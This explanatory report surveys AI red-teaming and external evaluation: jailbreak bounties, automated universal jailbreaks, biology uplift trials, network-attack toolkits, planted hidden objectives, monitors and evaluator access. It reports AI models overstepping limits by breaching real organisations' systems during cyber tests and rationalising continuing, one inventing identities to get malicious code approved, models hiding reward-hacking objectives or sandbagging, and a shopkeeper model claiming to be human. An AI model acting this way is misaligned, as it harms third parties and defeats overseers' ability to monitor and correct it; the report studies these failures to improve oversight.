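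By March 2026, Anthropic had made the bounty permanent. Participants can report an attack at any time and get free access to a model with the same filters that currently protect Anthropic's most advanced public model. The *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets the model to answer a set of biological questions. The target changes whenever Anthropic updates the system, so earlier participants can test it again without a new competition.

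### Why the number of flaws levels off

Suppose a system has 20 flaws. In each round, testers find 30 per cent of the remaining flaws and the developer fixes them, but the new version adds one flaw. The system then has an average of 15 flaws after one round, 11.5 after two and 9.05 after three.

If a round starts with F flaws, the next starts with 0.7F + 1. The number stops falling when each round removes as many flaws as the new version adds, which happens when 0.3F = 1, so F is about 3.3. After ten rounds the system has 3.8 flaws, and further rounds will never bring the number below 3.3.

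The floor is the number of flaws each version adds divided by the share that each round removes. If testers and developers removed 60 per cent of the flaws in each round, the floor would fall to about 1.7. If each version added two flaws, it would rise to about 6.7. Halving the number of flaws a developer introduces therefore lowers the floor as much as doubling the share removed. Progress also looks slower as the programme goes on. The first round reduces the total by five and the tenth by only 0.2, but if the programme then stopped, the total would rise by one with every version.

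Real programmes are likely to do worse, because some flaws are harder to find than others. If the testers' methods can't detect five of the original 20 flaws, for example, the total levels off near 8.3, even if they can detect every flaw that later versions add. A redesign can help because it may remove a whole class of flaws, including some that nobody has found.

UK AISI's results are consistent with a floor above zero. It has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, though they have become much harder to find for some models and subjects. Experts needed about 40 times as long to find one for biological misuse in one system as in another released six months earlier, an increase that Computer Weekly describes as from minutes to several hours. This shows that safeguards can improve a great deal while remaining breakable, but it doesn't show that repeated testing caused the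 improvement.

### Whether sustained access finds more

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that ongoing work with outside testers finds things a single evaluation would miss. Some of the premises behind this argument are better supported than others.

Some serious flaws are visible only to people who know the system well. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent is good evidence for this, since it depended on seeing how two apparently harmless flaws could be combined with a third weakness. Anthropic also says that government testers tailored some of their attacks to its defences.

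The evidence is more mixed on whether testers need a long time to gain this knowledge. CAISI had worked with OpenAI for more than a year, but mostly on what the models could do. The project on the security of ChatGPT Agent took place in July 2025. A skilled team with early access and good documentation might learn enough in a few weeks.

The argument also assumes that fixing a system leaves or creates flaws that only a later round can find. This is almost certainly true. Anthropic found flaws in each of its four filter designs, and the Phi models needed more repairs after each new release. This is a reason to test again, but not necessarily with the same testers, since a new team could run the later round.

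It is still unclear whether continuity itself helps, because it usually comes with extra hours and better access. UK AISI had months to work, unusually deep access and regular conversations with OpenAI's engineers, and any of these could explain its results. Nobody has published a comparison with a similar team that had the same access and total hours but worked in separate short engagements.

Most of the evidence comes from the organisations involved, which have an interest in showing that the partnerships work. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says that in-depth access was necessary for the work, but the findings are in the companies' posts. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) likewise refers readers to the companies for details. The accounts do establish that outside testers found real flaws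 and that the companies fixed many of them. It is plausible, but so far unproven, that testers find more per hour with sustained access than through repeated short engagements.

### How far automation can replace people

Automation is already better than people at rerunning known attacks on every new version of a system. Developers can also use automated attacks to improve a safeguard directly, as Anthropic did when it trained its filters on attacks written by a language model.

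The need to invent new attacks used to be a clearer reason to use human testers. But by September 2025, the government teams working with Anthropic had built a system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports a fully automated attack that succeeded against leading safeguards without starting from a human-written attack. It would be a mistake to plan a programme assuming that machines can only copy attacks people have already tried.

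Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), who work for Dreadnode, say in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* that the company's AI agent cuts red-teaming from weeks to hours. A user describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, runs them and writes up the results. In their case study, about 85 per cent of attacks succeeded against Meta's Llama Scout model. They hope to save mainly the weeks spent assembling attack software. That would help a busy team, but UK AISI spent months on a different task, attacking safeguards as OpenAI changed them. A high success rate against one openly available model is also weak evidence of how the agent would do against a heavily guarded product.

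People still have to decide which harms matter and check that automated scores measure what they are meant to. When Microsoft's red team tested Phi-3, it checked and corrected the scores from its own software. For Phi-3.5, it had fluent speakers test the model by hand because there were few earlier examples of multilingual testing to follow. An automated system may optimise for whatever its grader rewards, much as Anthropic's bounty participants used long answers to score well.

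For now, automation can do much of the repetitive work in a long programme and a growing part of the search for new attacks. It does less to speed up repairs. If a tool finds ten times as many flaws, somebody still has to work out which of them share a cause, choose between a patch and a redesign, and check that the change hasn't broken something else. A developer that speeds up testing without hiring people to do this work will probably have more known flaws waiting to be fixed.

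## Red-teaming as experiment

Experimental red-teaming starts from a question, such as whether an AI model helps a beginner do laboratory work, whereas a team working through test-fix-retest cycles looks for whatever is wrong with a system. Researchers answer the question by comparing, for example, people who have the model with people who don't, one model with another, or a model with human experts.

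Someone looking for flaws needs only one attack that works, but a single success means little in an experiment. If a beginner using a model completes a difficult procedure, the researchers still need to know how many beginners would have completed it without one. They also have to decide in advance what to measure, whereas someone looking for flaws can follow whatever looks promising.

Benchmark testers also make comparisons, but they compare answers to a fixed list of questions. According to Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), Claude went from doing worse than world-class virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting to comfortably beating them within a year. That result doesn't show how much Claude would help a beginner. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that experts write the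 questions in such tests, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

Much of the published experimental work comes from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, whose stated mission is to produce evidence of emerging risks and prototype defences against them. In one of its simpler comparisons, the team entered Claude in cybersecurity competitions designed mainly for people. Anthropic reports that in 2025 Claude often finished in the top quarter but lagged behind the best human teams on the hardest challenges.

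### Two uplift studies in biology

In an uplift study, researchers randomly divide people into a group with an AI model and a group without one, then give both groups the same task. The difference in their performance is the uplift. With large enough groups, random assignment makes it unlikely that the people with the model were better at the task to begin with.

In March 2025, Anthropic reported on small studies in which participants planned, in writing only, how someone might acquire a biological weapon. Some participants were Anthropic employees and others came from Sepal AI, an outside organisation. The groups with recent Claude models seemed to do better than those with only the internet, but even the best plan written with Claude's help contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic also asked biodefence experts to test the model. Some saw improvements in its knowledge,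 while others thought its plans had too many critical failures to work. The company concluded that its models couldn't reliably guide a novice through the key practical steps.

The main weakness of these studies is that they measured written plans. The participants also used different versions of Claude, which makes the results hard to combine. People from Sepal AI used two preview versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of which Anthropic had designed to refuse less often. Employees used either another preview or the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

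Hong and colleagues studied the question in a laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The study had 39 four-hour sessions, and staff gave safety training but no technical help.

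The researchers registered their main measure before the trial, so they couldn't pick a more flattering one afterwards. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The researchers lowered the standard for one task after the trial ended, but before the people analysing the data learned who had been in which group.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so, as did five of the 76 without them. The difference was not statistically significant. Success was far rarer than the surveyed subject experts and skilled forecasters had expected.

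| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6 per cent to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it, by the researchers' own calculation. A standard sample-size formula suggests that a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval is correspondingly wide, ranging from a cut of three-quarters in the completion rate to a rate 2.6 times as high.

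Other measures point to a modest benefit. In the cell-culture task, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also split the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so there may have been no benefit, but a very large average benefit looks unlikely.

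The two studies are compatible. Hong and colleagues gave their participants newer models than Anthropic had used, so weaker AI is unlikely to explain their smaller effect. Models probably help more with writing a plan than with carrying it out by hand. Both laboratory groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A developer who judges risk from written plans may therefore overestimate what a novice can do. But a laboratory trial with nine successes in total is weak evidence that the models are safe.

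### Simulated networks

Anthropic worked with Carnegie Mellon University to test Claude on simulated networks of about 50 machines. Claude had to explore a network and carry an attack through several stages, as a real intruder would, whereas many security challenges involve finding one flaw in one program.

Claude couldn't do this on its own. The researchers then gave it Incalmo, a toolkit that turns a model's general ideas into specific computer commands. With the toolkit, Claude and other models reproduced an attack similar to a known theft of personal data from a credit reporting agency.

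The researchers later ran the comparison on a larger scale, using 40 simulated networks. *Incalmo* (2025) reports that leading models largely failed with the best existing techniques, but reached the critical data in 37 of the networks with the toolkit. Even smaller models succeeded in most of the networks, and the toolkit mattered more than model size. A red team that tested only the bare models would have badly underestimated what an attacker with good software could do with them.

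The same researchers built the toolkit and the networks, so the toolkit may work less well on networks designed by somebody else. The result was also soon out of date. Anthropic had predicted in March 2025 that better models might make such toolkits unnecessary, and a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded on a minority of the networks with only standard open-source tools. Anthropic could detect this change because it still had the networks and could rerun the test.

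### A robot dog

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an uplift study with a robot. The company randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude. Each team had a day to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with software the team had written, and finally without human control.

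The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. The other team believed incorrect information online and discarded the easiest way to connect. The organisers eventually gave that team a hint, which probably narrowed the gap. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

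The effective sample size was closer to two than to eight, because teammates share ideas and mistakes. One person who was good with hardware could account for much of the difference.

The experiment became more informative when Anthropic repeated it. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the same tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the model took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361. The model still couldn't push the ball back accurately. But in August 2025 Anthropic had found that its best model couldn't do the tasks alone, and less than a year later Opus 4.7 did most of them faster than the human teams had.

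### An office shop

Project Vend was more open-ended. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company that had already tested models on a simulated vending business, restocked the shelves. Anthropic and Andon Labs wanted to see how a model would manage a real business for weeks at a time.

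The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told people to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also spent part of two days claiming to be human, and promised to deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic never worked out what caused this. Nobody would have thought to write a test for this behaviour, which is a good reason to run trials without a fixed script.

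A second phase, which Anthropic described in another report called *Project Vend* (2025), went better. The company used newer models, gave the shopkeeper better tools, added a second AI agent as its manager, and opened shops in New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But Anthropic kept changing the set-up, so its figures don't show how much each change helped. For example, discounts fell by about 80 per cent after Anthropic added the manager, yet the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspected the business had improved despite the manager, and gave more credit to a rule that the shopkeeper must check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

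Employees kept looking for ways to exploit the shop. One persuaded the shopkeeper that a colleague had been elected chief executive, and others tried to buy gold bars below market value. After many months they began to lose interest, so Anthropic handed control to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who found new ways to get things for free.

Whether this counts as red-teaming is debatable. The model's task was to run a profitable business, and many of its failures came from ordinary trading. Companies often pilot new software on their own staff, and if every pilot that revealed a fault counted as red-teaming, the term would no longer imply that people had tried hard to break the system.

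On the other hand, a red team looks for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses, and it doesn't always need an attacker to find them. The definition in the 2023 US executive order doesn't strictly require one. Anthropic wanted to know whether a model could acquire and manage money over long periods, an ability it thought criminals could use to fund their activities. Claude's claim to be human was also a weakness, and it appeared without anyone trying to provoke it.

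Project Vend is probably best described as a field trial that included some red-teaming. Anthropic says that employees tried to make the model running the shop misbehave as soon as they could talk to it, and that it refused their requests for instructions for making harmful substances. The employees' tricks are evidence that someone could exploit the shop, but Anthropic recounts them as anecdotes and gives no success rate. The profit figures are evidence of how well the model could trade when its customers were unusually keen to cheat it.

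### Testing the testers

Researchers can learn how likely a red team is to miss a flaw by planting one and seeing whether the team finds it.

Marks and colleagues ran a red-teaming experiment at Anthropic in 2025. One group trained a language model to exploit known biases in the reward model, the automated system that scores a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Other teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Depending on their access, they could test its behaviour, examine its internal workings or search its training data.

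Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026). The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without it failed.

So skilled auditors can find a hidden objective if they have enough access, but four teams are too few to show how reliably. If every team had only a 50 per cent chance, three or more of the four would still succeed about 31 per cent of the time. And since only one team lacked the training data, its failure might have had another cause. *AuditBench* cites a second experiment that also suggests access matters, in which auditors who could only send prompts and read replies failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests. Many outside testers have no more access than that, so a developer shouldn't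 be very reassured if they report no sign of a hidden objective.

The planted flaw also has to be hard to find. *AuditBench* notes that a model that confesses when asked is a poor stand-in for one that conceals its aims. The paper therefore compares auditing tools on models trained to have many different hidden behaviours and to resist confessing to different degrees. This approach is still limited because people can plant only the kinds of flaw they have already imagined.

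### Who takes part, and with which model

Employees are convenient subjects because they are nearby and a company can trust them with an unreleased model. They can also distort a result in either direction. In Project Fetch, all the participants normally used Claude every day, and those who had to work without it said this felt strange. Anthropic expects the gap between those with and without Claude would be narrower among people less used to AI, so the result probably overstates the uplift for such people. In Project Vend, the staff were probably harder on the shop than ordinary customers would have been.

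Weak elicitation usually makes a model look less capable than it is. Hong and colleagues gave participants four hours of training in using AI models, and 40 per cent of the group with models never uploaded an image for analysis. They may have missed much of what the models could do, although people who used the models more didn't do noticeably better at cell culture. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They measured what mostly inexperienced people achieved with ordinary chatbots, whereas a determined attacker might practise for months or have a toolkit like Incalmo. A red team has to decide which kind of user it wants to study before it designs the experiment.

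Models also change while a study is running. During a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues that ended on 22 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 to participants on 18 August. The researchers gave participants both models as they became available. This kept the trial up to date, but participants used different models at different stages, so the researchers knew less precisely what they were testing. Their paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session.

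A standing programme can respond by keeping the tasks and earlier results and testing each new model against them, as Anthropic did with the robot. Repeating a ten-minute test is much easier than repeating eight weeks of laboratory work with 153 people, so the most realistic evidence is likely to be among the oldest.

### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

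In each test, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards because the purpose was to measure what they could do.

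Neither Anthropic nor the two organisations it had managed to reach by then had noticed the intrusions. In a letter, US Representative Casar's office criticised the company for leaving the earliest incident undetected for roughly three months. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as severe. Separately, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

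Anthropic's explanation changed too. In July, it described the three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently believed that everything they found was part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too much on the models' written reasoning.

Anthropic had reached this view partly by experiment. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record of the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real had little effect on the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing its task.

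Anthropic also built a simulation of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The company is cautious about this comparison because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was true in this test. Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. None of them had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the situation was real or simulated.

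Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began the review. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 31 August, reports that the pause on internal tests was brief, while outside organisations testing unreleased models had to wait for new conditions. The company also paused higher-risk training environments, in which models learn by attempting tasks, for several weeks. Nolan (2026) notes that only one other leading AI company, OpenAI, had previously revealed such a pause in training.

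Internal tests resumed once Anthropic had installed a monitor that blocks attempts to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its high-risk cyber tests to more strongly isolated systems. For tests by outside organisations, it set these conditions:

- Tests run without internet access by default, and the tester checks the isolation before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape under close human supervision, so that the tester can find weaknesses in the environment.
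- The tester confirms that the task can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way outside the permitted area.
- The instructions state which targets and actions are allowed.
- A monitor watches the run continuously, and any breach ends it.

Before a test that needs internet access, Anthropic and the tester must determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted targets. By the end of August, outside tests had resumed on these terms, and most of the training had resumed too. Some high-risk training environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor.

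These conditions address the failure that allowed the four incidents, which Anthropic believes would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. But a test without internet access is a less realistic guide to how a model behaves when it has access. Monitoring can also fail. When Anthropic tried a monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning after a run, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. The new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

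Most of the public evidence about the four incidents comes from Anthropic. The company has signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate them for an initial eight weeks. METR will have wide access to the records, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

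## Where the red team sits and what it can stop

METR doesn't report to anyone at Anthropic, but its investigation of the four incidents depends on records that only Anthropic can provide. When people call a red team independent, they may mean that the developer doesn't manage it, fund it, control its access or control the publication of its findings. Few teams are independent in all four respects.

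Authority is the power to delay a release or change its terms, and it is separate from independence. A company's own testers may have little independence but still stop a launch if the chief executive listens to them. An outside critic who needs nobody's permission may have no power to do so.

### Anthropic's Frontier Red Team

Logan Graham has led Anthropic's Frontier Red Team since November 2022. In a CV filed with the US Congress, he describes building a team of 15 researchers and dozens of outside contractors. Goldman (2025), in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models*, reports about the same number of researchers and places the team in the company's policy division, under co-founder Jack Clark. Anthropic's other safety and security teams, including the one that improves Claude's refusals, sat under its technical leadership.

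Graham told Goldman that his team exists to protect society from Anthropic's own products. The team ran thousands of tests to help the company decide which safeguards a model needed. It also had explicit instructions to publicise its findings, which Goldman describes as unusual among AI companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept their red teams closer to technical security and research.

In March 2026, Anthropic moved the team into a new body, the Anthropic Institute, along with its researchers who study the economy and AI's effects on society. Clark leads the institute as Head of Public Benefit. It started with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Public Policy, which promotes the company's positions on subjects such as export controls, is a separate team under Sarah Heck.

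The red team therefore kept the same senior boss but moved further from the people who lobby for the company. It is still part of Anthropic, which pays its staff and controls the models they test. Clark said at the launch that he had "no concerns" about research funding.

### Distance from the product

The main reason to keep a red team out of the product's reporting line is incentives. A product manager usually does well when the product ships on time. If the testers report to that manager, a serious finding is bad news for the person who decides their pay and their next project. Without lying, they could still call the flaw an edge case, wait for more evidence, or spend their time on problems that are easy to fix. Testers whose boss doesn't depend on the launch have less reason to do this.

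Managers can also soften a warning as they pass it up. If it had to go through three managers, each with an 80 per cent chance of passing it on unsoftened, it would reach the top intact only about half the time. A team that reports directly to a senior executive avoids most of those steps.

Placing a red team outside the product group can limit its access. Testers may get models late, miss design changes, and not know which engineer to ask about a strange result. When UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards, it worked closely with the company's engineers. A separate team may also have less influence, because engineers can dismiss its findings as the work of people who don't understand the product.

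Both sides of this argument can be right. Suppose a team inside the product group finds 60 per cent of the serious flaws, but only half of its warnings reach the company's leaders intact, so they learn of 30 per cent of the flaws. If 90 per cent of a separate team's warnings reach them intact, they learn of more flaws from that team as long as it finds more than a third of them. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones, but the example suggests that testers should report to someone outside the product group while still working alongside its engineers.

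Placing a red team in a policy division creates a different problem, because its findings may serve the company's lobbying or marketing. Jen Weedon, who researches AI red-teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that the team's position probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington. She also thought it showed how "security and safety talk doubles as strategy". Wendy Anderson, a former US Defense Department staffer, thought companies known for safety and transparency could help shape the rules and win access to the most valuable government work.

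In its lobbying, Anthropic had told the White House that it expected very powerful AI systems by late 2026 or early 2027, and Clark said this forecast came directly from the kinds of test the red team was running. He added that models couldn't have learned the answers in advance, because Anthropic had never published the tests. Keeping them unpublished also makes it hard for outsiders to check the forecast.

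Clark told Goldman that putting the team under policy was "very intentional", because he wanted it to produce evidence for both company decisions and public debate. He expected its work to lead eventually to "a far larger market for AI systems than exists today", but said the main reason for the work was safety.

Clark's reply is reasonable but incomplete. Evidence can be correct and still help the company that publishes it, and a government deciding how to regulate AI needs to know what the models can do. The greater risk lies in which questions the team chooses. Findings about catastrophic misuse support Anthropic's public case that AI is powerful and needs careful developers, while findings about everyday harm to its users mostly embarrass it. Some critics say the company pays too little attention to present-day harms. Separating the red team from Public Policy should reduce the pressure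 to choose questions that suit the company, though Clark's institute also has to tell the public about AI's risks.

### Decisions to delay or change a release

Herb Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told Goldman that the test of Anthropic's seriousness was whether it would "put its business interests second" when its policy team raised legitimate national security concerns. He thought nobody could yet know whether it would, partly because the company might have different leaders by the time it had to choose.

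TIME reported that Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, for ten days. That is some evidence that the company would delay a launch, but a ten-day delay is fairly minor, and we can infer little from it about what Anthropic would do if a finding required six months of repairs while a competitor was about to release a better model.

The red team's influence is clearer with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. According to Goldman, the team's assessments led the company to release the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), stricter protections that it had never applied to a model before. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that evaluators had found the model might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic tightened its security against theft of the model and added safeguards to block dangerous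 questions about weapons. It called the decision "precautionary and provisional".

Anthropic's safety policy already tied protections to test results, so the red team didn't need a veto to influence them. Such a rule can give testers a kind of authority, because executives who want to ignore a result have to break or change a published policy.

But the company's leaders can change the policy. In 2023, Anthropic promised that by the time it reached ASL-3, it would define the next level, ASL-4, including the warning signs its tests would look for. Obsolete found that the policy in force when Opus 4 came out gave only high-level thresholds for ASL-4 and left out those detailed tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that it had restructured the levels in October 2024, and that it had published its revisions. Version 3, from 2026, went further and dropped the commitment to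 slow down or stop unilaterally if the company couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, raised this change.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin with a list of decisions that had hurt the company in some way, including delaying its Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepts that they did, but suspects that Anthropic had to make several of them for other reasons.

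OpenAI's clearest case came in September 2026, when it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving a release is a bigger step than a ten-day hold, and it suggests that test results can stop a launch at OpenAI. But the company was also under heavy political pressure after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so it's hard to say how much the same results would have counted a year earlier.

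These cases are a biased sample, because a company has good reason to tell people that it delayed a model for safety but very little reason to reveal that it released one over its red team's objections. Measuring a team's authority would require a list of all its objections, including the ones that executives overruled.

### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the UK institute

The UK's AI Security Institute is staffed and funded separately from the companies whose models it tests, but it still needs them to hand over the models. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the decision had caused concern in the British government and at the institute.

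Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations because the model could do sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that people might misuse. That doesn't fully explain the decision, because the institute had tested the previous model, Mythos 5, which was also limited to selected US organisations. Anthropic had paused some outside cybersecurity tests that summer, which may be part of the reason.

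Weeks before Anthropic withheld its next model, the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent had tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and invented identities to persuade a person to approve it. The person refused, and investigators found no real harm. There is no public evidence that Anthropic withheld the model because of this report. But if testers think they could lose access to the next model over an unwelcome finding, they may become more careful about what they publish, even if the developer never threatens them.

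Britain's Cabinet Office said that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and other companies, and neither side announced an end to the relationship. The institute could still find flaws in Mythos 5.1 after release, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before anyone used the model.

### The promise of employee-like access

In an essay that same September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access.

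The idea responds to a weakness in earlier outside testing. External evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release, although OpenAI had supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and outside teams tested GPT-5 for deception, cyber attacks and other risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator also needs to see how the company works, for example to judge whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

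The first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Anthropic has also had a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture could still do honest work, but a harsh report might put a much larger commercial relationship at risk.

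METR, a non-profit, has a better funding arrangement. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That October, Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access, which it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the developer they assess.

Ties to AI companies can be social as well as financial. SE Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but disclosure doesn't remove the conflict. The conflict is also hard to avoid, since the people who understand these models best have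 often worked, studied or lived alongside the people who build them.

In early October, while negotiating the agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports.

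Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the three levels of access that Anthropic settled on. Evaluators at the lowest level do a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started at this level by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a company risk report. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is at the top level, with similar publication rights and much wider access.

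### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Apollo's task is to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot the same size as METR's team at Anthropic but with narrower access.

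| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Conversations mainly with staff OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings about risks, incidents and practices | Two public reports; OpenAI can't cut a finding simply because it is unfavourable |
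| Redactions | Narrowly defined, and METR can question them publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI didn't mention that stronger promise when it presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact on outside assessment that companies signed in September.

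Of the other three organisations, METR can set its own priorities, but only within one large training run that OpenAI has selected. IT Pro reports that Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire examines the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but the public will learn less from it than from an assessment written for outsiders.

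*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

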